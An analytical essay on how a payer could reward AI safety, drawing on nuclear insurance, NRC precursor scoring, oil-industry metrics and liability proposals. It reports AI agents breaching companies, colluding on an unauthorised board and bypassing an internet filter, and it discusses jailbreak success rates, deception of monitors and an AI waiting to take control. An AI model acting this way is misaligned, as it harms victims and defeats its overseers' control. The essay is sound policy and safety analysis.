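A payer's own losses can influence what it chooses to measure. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage. ANI would have paid at most $375 million for such an accident at one American site that year, less than 0.2% of the damage. It therefore had no more to lose from an accident that large than from one that did $375 million of damage.

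Most claims on ANI have not involved a meltdown. Arceneaux and colleagues report that Three Mile Island is the only significant nuclear accident to have led to an American liability claim. Most of the other claims came from workers, or from neighbours who blamed illness or loss of property value on routine releases within the legal limits. By the end of 2018 ANI had dealt with 243 incidents, which cost about $371 million to investigate and defend. Ten class actions accounted for $291 million of that. ANI found no relationship between the radiation dose a claimant alleged and the cost of fighting the claim.

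An insurer with this history has good reason to watch routine releases closely, since even a harmless one can start an expensive lawsuit. ANI's 2004 slides give two conflicting sets of weights for routine releases in the Engineering Rating Factor, and the conflict remains unresolved. Under either set, a plant could lower its premium by reducing releases without making a meltdown less likely. ANI has not said that its capped losses influenced these weights, so that explanation is an inference from the claims record. Low releases may be a sign that a plant is well run in other ways, but an operator could reduce them without improving anything else.

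ANI's price structure also indicates that it charged mainly for small and medium losses, whereas a payer worried about catastrophe most wants to prevent large ones. In 1998 the NRC published the scale that ANI used to price a $200 million policy. Each million dollars of cover cost less than the one before. The first $10 million accounted for about 43% of the price and the last $140 million for about 28%.

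Policyholders also pressed for lower prices. After talks with them, ANI and its partner pool cut premiums by 20% in 1991 and by another 15% in 1992. In 1995 the operators asked for more reductions, arguing that the industry's claims record was good and the reserve large enough. The NRC accepted both points but agreed with the insurers that past experience did not necessarily predict the future, particularly for illnesses that take decades to appear. An AI insurer with only a handful of customers should expect similar pressure after a few years without large claims.

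### The odds behind the premiums

Nuclear power is one of Trout's case studies of insurers pricing catastrophic risks. He reports that premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once in 20,000, and that the insurers were closer to the truth. The official estimate, from the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, was for core melts. The comparison supports Trout's case for insurance. He works for the AI insurer, but it did not fund the research.

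Insurers do not publish such odds, so somebody has to work backwards from the premiums. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, did this for the NRC. They assumed that a premium R must cover the insurer's expenses, which take a share N of it, and its losses. If major accidents cause a share F of all losses and each costs the insurer S, the implied yearly chance of one is

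P = R × F × (1 − N) / S.

For ANI's liability cover, the average premium was $380,000, expenses took 30% of it, and major accidents caused about 99% of losses. That left about $263,000 a year to pay for major accidents. Chernick and colleagues estimated that one would cost between $73 million and $93 million, which implies a chance of a major accident of between 1 in 353 and 1 in 277 a year. They made similar calculations for three other kinds of cover.

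| Insurance in 1981 | Yearly premium per reactor | Implied chance of a major loss per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| ANI, harm to the public | $380,000 (average) | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353 |
| ANI, damage to the plant | $1.0–1.75 million | 1 in 327 to 1 in 571 |
| Nuclear Mutual Limited, damage to the plant | $1.38 million | 1 in 426 |
| NEIL, replacement power | $1.51 million | 1 in 187 |

Chernick and colleagues treated these figures as preliminary. A premium also includes profit and a reward for taking on an uncertain risk, and it may leave room for refunds, as ANI's did. These additions push the implied odds above what the insurer believes.

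The record available in 1981 covered 517 reactor-years of American light-water reactors, or 416 without the small early ones, and included one wrecked reactor, at Three Mile Island. That accident rate was very close to the insurers' figures and far from the official one. At the official rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in 517 reactor-years would have been about 2.6%.

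But the premiums dated from 1981, two years after the accident, and may simply have reflected it. A fairer test uses prices from before the accident. Chernick and colleagues cite a 1973 calculation by Herbert Denenberg, who derived a chance of 1 in 1,700 from the price of the last million dollars of liability cover. They doubted his method because operators had to buy the whole amount, so the price of the last million might mean little.

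The insurers' estimate of 1 in 400 looks too high against the longer record. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, assuming about a hundred reactors a year since 1981, without a second accident like Three Mile Island. A rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about a dozen. The observed rate of about 1 in 5,000 is four times the official estimate and about a twelfth of the insurers'. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, which is also closer to the official estimate. Denenberg's estimate of 1 in 1,700 is the closest to both records.

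The insurers may still have been about right for the reactors of 1979. Operators and regulators made major changes after Three Mile Island to reduce the accident rate, but one accident is too little evidence to show how far it fell. The insurers' prices soon matched a bad record that the official model had treated as very unlikely. This does not show that insurers can foresee a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which a payer for AI safety would need them to do.

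### Good ratings at Davis-Besse

Trout also cites research by Gudgel, who found that the Engineering Rating Factor tracked the ratings plants received from the NRC and INPO. This suggests that ANI's scores were not arbitrary, and agreement among several inspectors can give a payer some reassurance. But the three bodies did not judge plants independently. ANI counts performance under regulation in a plant's operating history, and its engineers keep in touch with the NRC and INPO, so some agreement was inevitable. Their ratings would also agree if all three overlooked the same kind of danger.

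The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had good ratings when workers discovered in March 2002 that boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. The acid came from cooling water that had leaked through a cracked nozzle. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC later scored the episode among the most serious near misses in its records.

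Most of the indicators recorded things like emergency shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and radioactive releases. Slow corrosion affects none of these until the steel gives way. Some of the decisions that kept the indicators good also let the hole grow. Cleaning and inspecting the lid required a shutdown, and the owner, FirstEnergy, had put off doing it thoroughly. It had also persuaded the NRC to let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which the agency wanted the nozzles checked.

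The plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. A year with the worst possible Engineering Rating Factor would have cost an average single-reactor plant $217,500. FirstEnergy failed to find the corrosion early even though it had far more money at stake than any insurer's rating could have added.

In its defence, the industry points to the overall trend. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), says that every NRC and INPO indicator improved over twenty years. It adds that NRC risk models showed risk falling by a factor of three to seven for a range of plants, because equipment had become more reliable and fewer events had tested the safety systems. A fall in modelled risk is better evidence than a rise in ratings, since the models work through the steps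 from a broken pump to a damaged core. But the modellers have to think of those steps beforehand, and before 2002 few would have given much weight to a reactor lid rusting from the outside.

### Injury rates in the oil industry

Oil companies have often tied bonuses to injury rates, which are easy to count and frequent enough to compare from year to year. The usual measure is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Recordable injuries include all those that need more than first aid, and a death counts as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches.

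On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. Hot liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire near trailers full of contractors. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004. Managers had taken the low rate as a sign of safety. The bonus scheme also measured safety by injuries, and it gave much more weight to costs.

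The rate was probably accurate but still misleading. Gloves, handrails and careful lifting reduce everyday injuries, but they do nothing about faulty level gauges or an outdated vent stack. Investigators later distinguished personal safety from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A company can improve personal safety for years while process safety gets worse, particularly if a limited budget and the managers' bonuses both favour personal safety.

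Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, and nine of the 11 people killed in the 2010 explosion were its employees. In its statement to shareholders the following year, the company nonetheless called 2010 the "best year in safety performance" in its history. It paid its executives part of their safety bonus, which made up a quarter of the bonus formula. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety money to a fund for the victims' families.

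Besides the injury rate, Transocean used a "total potential severity rate", for which staff scored each incident by how much harm it could have done to workers. The measure is meant to catch dangerous events that happen to end well, but a total across thousands of small incidents can fall even in a year with an enormous one. The directors had withheld the safety bonus for 2009, after four deaths, and a rule cancelling it after any fatal accident would have avoided the embarrassment. But such a rule only penalizes a disaster after it happens, so it gives no warning.

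The industry responded by changing what it counted. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board had asked for national indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published them as Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. They apply to refineries and petrochemical plants, not drilling rigs. API arranged them in four tiers, from rare and serious events to common and minor ones.

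| Tier | What a plant counts | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and other escapes of material with serious consequences, such as a death, a costly fire or a large toxic release | Public reporting, comparison between companies |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | Public reporting, comparison between companies |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as a pressure beyond the safe limit or a relief valve opening | The plant itself |
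| 4 | The state of the safeguards, such as overdue inspections and unfinished repairs | The plant itself |

Unlike the injury rate, all four tiers concern how refinery explosions happen. The tiers also reflect a trade-off between frequent events and relevant ones. A single refinery may go a year or more without a Tier 1 event, so its rate is weak evidence of whether it is improving. Tier 3 events are more frequent, but each plant defines its own safe limits and could reduce its count by widening them. API therefore does not recommend Tiers 3 and 4 for comparing companies. A payer that rewarded the best performers would have to rely on Tiers 1 and 2, which are slower to register change and less informative.

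The United Steelworkers, a union that represents refinery workers, left the committee that drafted the standard, complaining that company representatives outnumbered its own. Whoever writes the definitions decides which events count, so a body that pays AI developers based on incident figures would need someone other than the developers to write the definitions.

### Deposit insurance

The closest case in finance is deposit insurance. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has charged riskier banks higher premiums since 1993, based on supervisors' ratings and financial ratios, with a more elaborate scorecard for large banks. In the spring of 2023 three large banks failed within two months, costing the insurance fund more than $30 billion. One was Silicon Valley Bank, which supervisors had rated satisfactory overall from 2017 to 2021. It had put depositors' money into long-term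 bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and more than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Both facts were visible in the bank's accounts, but the FDIC did not charge enough for the combination. It had decades of bank failures with which to calibrate its formula, far more failures than ANI had accidents, yet the formula did poorly when banks failed for a somewhat different reason. The surviving banks paid most of the bill through a special charge based on their uninsured deposits.

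## Near misses and incident counts

Near misses are an obvious candidate for a payment basis because they are much more common than catastrophes. But a plain count, like the oil industry's injury rate, doesn't reflect how serious each event was. The NRC instead estimates how close each event at an American reactor came to disaster. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme grew out of a 1978 review that urged the agency to learn more from operating experience, and the inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

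### How the NRC scores an event

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency screens event reports. Operators must by law report certain events to the agency. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. Its reviewers can also flag for further analysis any other event they think could have damaged the reactor core. This screening eliminates about 85% of reports.

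An NRC analyst reviews the rest. A quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event posed little risk. If it is not, the analyst uses the agency's computer model of that plant, which contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed, leaves the other probabilities unchanged and recalculates the probability of core damage. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or cooled the reactor some other way. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment on anything the agency plans to call a precursor.

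The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had failed and what still worked. Suppose a storm cuts off outside power to a plant with two emergency generators, each of which fails 4% of the time. Both fail together 0.2% of the time, slightly more than 4% of 4% (0.16%), because one cause can disable both. If the crew then has a 5% chance of failing to restore cooling in time, the score is 0.002 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. If one generator was already out for repair when the storm arrived, the score is 0.04 × 0.05, or one in 500, which is twenty times as high.

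The NRC also scores periods when equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, based on how much the failure raised the chance of core damage. If the plant in the example loses outside power in 3% of years, and one generator was broken for three months, the chance of a power loss in that time was 0.75%. Multiplying this by the extra risk of core damage during such a loss (0.002 − 0.0001) gives a score of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

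The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds. An event is generally a precursor at one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse scored 6 in 1,000. A 1985 event at the same plant, in which the reactor lost its feedwater and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply, scored one in 100.

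### Severity against count

Suppose one AI developer has 40 incidents in a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of having become a catastrophe, and another has two, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. These probabilities add up to 0.00004 for the first developer and 0.002 for the second. The second developer's total is fifty times higher even though it had far fewer incidents, so a payer that rewarded low incident counts would reward the riskier developer.

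If every catastrophe has to pass through exactly one scored event, and the scores are right, a developer's average yearly total equals its expected number of catastrophes per year. Charging each developer its total multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe would give it as much reason to reduce the risk as society has. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of harm, the first developer would owe $40 million and the second $2 billion.

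At American nuclear reactors, the number of incidents can be a poor guide to their total risk. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspection findings added a tenth precursor, a generator that failed a test, for which the operator had filed no report. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A plain count would have given those two less than 3% of the weight.

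Scoring by severity brings back the problem of rare events, though. Two important precursors in ten years across roughly 95 reactors is about one per reactor every 475 years. The NRC can learn something from the industry total, but a payer that had to reward or charge a single operator would wait a very long time for the most severe precursors.

The scores also depend on both management and luck. On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both emergency generators ran until the crew restored outside power about 25 hours later. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, one of the two highest scores of the decade, although inspectors found no violation that was more than minor. A payer charging by score would have charged the operator for the storm, but would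 also have rewarded its preparation, because the score would have been about ten times higher without the plant's portable backup equipment.

That tenfold reduction depended on the analyst's assumptions. No reliability data suitable for the model existed for the portable equipment, so the analyst assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* also lists a formal staff disagreement with an earlier evaluation of the same storm. If the score had determined a bill, the operator would have had ample grounds to dispute it.

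### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Anyone who pays for fewer small incidents assumes that small and large ones have the same causes. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and claimed in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would also reduce the serious injuries at the top.

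*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two claims in the theory, that incident counts form a triangle and that minor and severe events have similar causes. The proportions do vary. British data from the mid-1990s had 207 major injuries for every death, while a 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. But a payer can accept variable proportions if minor and severe events share causes.

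Yorio and Moore had data on more than 25,000 workplaces. Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, told ISHN's *The safety triangle* that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with significant caveats, that minor incidents in American mines could predict deaths in a later year.

ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* describes safety professionals who doubt that minor incidents and serious injuries are directly related. A task force had gathered more than 70 fatal and near-fatal cases to study their causes separately. Anderson and Denkl argued in 2010 that attention to minor accidents in oil and gas had stalled progress on reducing deaths for five to eight years, even as minor accidents fell.

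Both sides can be right. A badly run mine probably has more injuries of every kind, so minor injuries predict deaths. But a mine that cuts its minor injuries may not have fewer deaths, as BP's experience at Texas City suggests. The mining results also concern deaths at work, which usually have more in common with injuries such as a broken arm than a refinery explosion does.

For AI, this means that a payer should count only incidents that share steps with a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is closer to a loss of control than a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, even if both have the same developer. The agent has left the place where its developer meant to keep it, acted without permission and gone unnoticed for a time.

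### What the 2026 incidents would score

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

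An NRC analyst would ask what else would have had to go wrong for this event to become a catastrophe. One way to answer is to multiply the probabilities that the agents would have carried on unnoticed, that they would have reached something capable of causing mass harm, and that the harm would have followed. A sceptic might choose 10%, 0.1% and 1%, for a score of one in a million, while a pessimist might choose 50%, 5% and 10%, for one in 400. Neither set of numbers is absurd, but the scores differ by a factor of 2,500. At a harm of $1 trillion, the charge would be $1 million using the sceptic's score and $2.5 billion using the pessimist's.

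The evidence narrows this range only a little. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, and after the victim had made it public, so the chance of their going unnoticed was not small. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. That makes this attack less likely to have turned into something worse, but it is weak evidence about what agents with another aim would have done. The NRC can base its models on decades of records on pumps and generators, but no similar records exist for the last two steps of the AI calculation.

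Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A payer counting incidents each quarter would have recorded none for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, because the company did not disclose the breaches until the third.

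The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Unlike the other figures, these include a known number of attempts, which gives a rate of about 8% of runs, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 14%. But an unsanctioned action in a test has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe itself. An assessor could score such results the way the NRC scores broken equipment. When a generator fails its monthly test, the agency asks how long the generator had been unable to work and what could have happened in that time. The assessor could similarly ask how long a model with the same fault had been in use, with what access and under whose supervision.

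*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident by 9 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. That query seems very unlikely to have caused a catastrophe, but the same filter might later have been needed to stop something worse.

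With so little evidence, a payer could at most sort such incidents into a few broad classes. The classes would depend on facts an investigator can establish, such as whether the agent reached systems outside the developer's control, how long it ran before anyone noticed, and whether a safeguard or luck stopped it.

### Which incidents developers must report

A payer can't classify incidents without reports, and the law requires few. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours from January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious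 incidents without undue delay.

These duties mostly cover harm that has already happened. Under the California law, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's one clear near-miss provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the duty did not apply. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires that harm has occurred, although its voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The NRC, by contrast, requires reports of many failures that hurt nobody, so it has more than a hundred reports a year to screen.

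### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would use the courts to make AI developers pay for near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or stops the courts from working. He would have the developer pay for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the outcome could have been much worse.

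In his example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the company owes $10 million in ordinary compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Splitting that amount among the participants would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, which are awarded beyond compensation for the plaintiff's own harm.

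Weil and the NRC put the probability in different places. The NRC asks how likely this particular event was to end in disaster. Weil asks how much uninsurable risk the company created when it trained and deployed the system, and divides that sum among the people it harmed. His formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the system. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

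Suppose N is $2 billion and a system does equal amounts of harm through bad advice, with an E of 0.2, and through deceiving its users, with an E of 1. The average E is 0.6, so the people who received bad advice would share $333 million and the people it deceived would share $1.67 billion. The weighting addresses the complaint about Heinrich's triangle because it ties money to small harms only to the extent that they share a remedy with the large one.

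Weil would estimate N using evaluations of the model. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and another the chance that it would take it if it could. If these were 10% and 1% and the harm were $1 trillion, that route would add $1 billion to N. The sum over the tested routes is a lower bound, because there may be others. The estimate is meant to be the one a reasonable developer would have made at the time, so the incident should not raise the probabilities evaluators assign, though it can help them decide which routes to study.

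Asked whether juries could manage this, Weil says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) that they only have to be roughly right on average, because the developer responds to the payment it expects. This works as long as the developer can pay. If juries make large errors, some awards will exceed the company's means and the court will collect only part of them, so the average payment will fall short. Weil believes that current insurance policies stop at around $10 billion, although he would let a company prove that it could buy more cover.

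He also answers the objection that nobody can estimate N by pointing out that every other way of reducing AI risk, including subsidies, depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. Juries would at least make theirs after seeing how a system failed. This is a fair reply to a regulator with a rival plan, but it doesn't remove the factor of 2,500 in the Hugging Face example.

American law would have to change as well. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let these damages far exceed ordinary compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times ordinary compensation. He thinks courts could make the change themselves but prefers legislation, because developers need to know the rule before the first case.

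### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula. In the scenario he calls "foom", an AI system that is working on improving itself finds a huge and secret advance, grows rapidly in ability, comes to have different goals, and escapes its owners' control before they notice or act. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, argues that so specific a disaster should have many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. Owners would be liable for those near misses even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

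D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that the law would fix, with M above zero and F above one. N here is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property from others.

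If M is $1 million, F is 3 and the harm is $10 million, the damages are $33 million for an accident that meets one condition, $891 million for four and about $72 billion for all eight. Hanson later added that victims should receive not much more than their actual harm, with the rest going to the public in some form. He regards the scheme as cheap insurance against being wrong, because few accidents will meet the conditions and trigger the extra penalties unless the danger is real.

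This formula is easier for a court to apply than Weil's because it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. But it assumes that each condition makes an accident worse by the same factor, and disputes over the conditions would be expensive. In the Hugging Face case, the software was plainly acting as an agent, but it is debatable whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent, whether the agents intended to deceive and whether they stole property. If F is 3, meeting those three conditions would multiply the bill by 27.

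A reader of *Foom Liability* on the forum LessWrong objected that liability is for harms, not risks. Hanson's and Weil's formulas do both require a victim, so no one can sue if an agent escapes its test environment and staff catch it before it hurts anybody. Such an escape may be as informative as the Hugging Face attack, and a government or insurer that pays by contract could include such escapes in its terms.

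### Removing the warning and keeping the danger

Either proposal could lead a developer to prevent small accidents but not reduce the large risk. For example, the developer might keep its system out of clinical trials and other settings where people could be hurt in ordinary ways and sue, without making the system any less likely to deceive.

Weil answers this with his weighting. A precaution that prevents the small harm but not the catastrophe lowers the ordinary compensation without lowering N, so the punitive damages stay the same. This no longer works if the precaution prevents every small harm, because the developer then never goes to court.

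The reply is also weaker when small harms merely become unlikely. Suppose N is $2 billion and the developer cuts the chance of any lawsuit from 50% to 5% without changing the catastrophic risk. Weil expects that courts would set C_T by the harm a system has actually done. Any award would then total $2 billion, and the developer's expected bill would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. If courts instead used the harm expected beforehand, as the formula is written, the award would rise to $40 billion to make up for the rarity of lawsuits. The expected bill would in theory stay at $2 billion, but the award would be four times what Weil thinks an insurer would cover.

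Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if these warning cases are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. People who fear a sudden takeover disagree, because an AI capable enough to take control might also be capable enough to wait until it was likely to succeed, leaving no failed attempts to punish. Hanson replies that lawsuits would then be rare and cost the industry little, which is true but gives no protection. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer pays something for the risk as soon as it deploys the model.

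### Cheaper ways to lower the number

A payer that rewards low counts gives the developer a reason to define incidents narrowly. AISI could report the same set of runs as 19 incidents, 10 or one, depending on whether it counts actions, runs or test campaigns. Seven hundred agents attacking one company could count as one incident or hundreds. A developer could also accurately describe a breach as a configuration mistake by its staff, which would keep it out of a category for misbehaving models. NRC analysts avoid some of this by scoring everything that went wrong in an event together, including equipment outages for routine maintenance that were nobody's fault.

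Developers can also keep incidents off their own records by having other companies do the work. A contractor can run the riskiest tests, and a customer can operate the agent under its own name, so a breach appears on the customer's record. Oil companies had the same opportunity, since contractors do much of their most dangerous work. A payer could prevent this by counting all of a model's incidents, wherever it runs. Weil described a similar approach for the courts to Filan, in which victims could sue the developer, the firm that adapted the model and the firm that deployed it. In most states, victims could collect the full amount from any one of these companies, which would then have to divide it among themselves.

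The easiest way to keep an incident count low is to not report incidents, or to keep logs too poor to reveal them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors stationed at nuclear plants who can compare what they see with what operators report. AI developers have no equivalent inspectors, although Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators.

### Paying for disclosure and severity

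The usual remedy is to reward prompt, complete reports instead of low counts. American aviation has done something like this since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The program doesn't pay for reports, which is sensible because paying for each one would produce many trivial reports. A reward that rose with severity would be worse, since a developer could earn more by having worse incidents. A developer should therefore pay a charge based on an incident's severity, reduced if it discloses the incident.

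That charge has a limit. Suppose a developer pays C for an incident it reports and Q for a hidden incident that outsiders expose, and outsiders expose a share d of hidden incidents. The developer will report only if C is less than d × Q. If outsiders expose one hidden incident in ten and the developer can pay at most $10 billion, C cannot exceed $1 billion. If the harm is $1 trillion, $1 billion is the full charge for an incident with a score of one in 1,000. Any worse incident would have to carry the same charge, or the developer would do better to hide it. Doubling the chance of exposure doubles the limit, so inspectors and rewards for whistleblowers are worth paying for even if they never find anything.

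We cannot tell from the NRC's experience whether such a scheme would work. The agency uses the precursor scores to follow industry trends and inform Congress, and sends the analyses to operators to learn from. It has kept the programme independent of its licensing work. Operators who comment on draft scores do not have a billion dollars at stake, so a payer for AI safety should expect more resistance from developers.

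Disclosure is easier to measure than severity. The payer can count how many of the incidents found by outsiders, such as victims, security researchers and other companies, the developer had already reported. If outsiders find ten and the developer had reported seven, its reports are about 70% complete, although with ten cases the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents, so OpenAI would have received no credit for reporting it. The measure misses incidents that never leave the developer's network. To cover those, a payer would need access to the logs or its own tests of whether agents can get out.

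## Red-team findings

Instead of waiting for incidents, a payer can hire people to cause them under controlled conditions. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make a system misbehave. Much of the red-teaming of AI models concerns misuse. Testers pose as, for example, terrorists who want help with a weapon, and try to get past the training and filters that should stop the model from answering. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

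A red team can report how many flaws it found, what share of its attempts succeeded, how many hours its experts needed, or how large a bounty it took to get a working attack. Any of these could serve as a payment basis, but each depends on how hard the testers tried as well as on how safe the system is.

### The same model under different testers

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It tested each model with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from publicly documented techniques and 500 that experts helped write. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk areas.

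The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, and the experts' attacks produced 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. If each attack counted once, the success rate on Grok was about 6% for the random attacks and 77% for the experts' attacks. Both rates are for the same model, so a payer can learn little from a success rate without knowing who attacked the model and how.

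FAR.AI also reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that finding one would cost more than $14,200, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. By the rule of three, if the attacks are like independent draws, an average cost of $4,700 would still leave a 5% chance of spending $14,200 and finding nothing.

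The number of flaws found also rises with how hard a developer looks. A developer that hires fifty testers will probably find more flaws than one that hires five, even if its model is safer. Paying developers for finding fewer flaws would discourage testing, much as paying for low incident counts discourages reporting.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is useful to a payer because a real attacker would also have to spend that time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, that were both supposed to refuse requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but the later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new technique. AISI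 has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as programs that monitor conversations in real time, and to finding and fixing jailbreaks faster. It found that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on the effort and money a developer puts into it. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. This is encouraging for a payer, because a developer could not collect the money just by building a more capable model.

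Progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that it took five hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to bypass those against other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models fifteen times easier to break. Anyone can download these models' files, and the developer cannot repair the downloaded copies.

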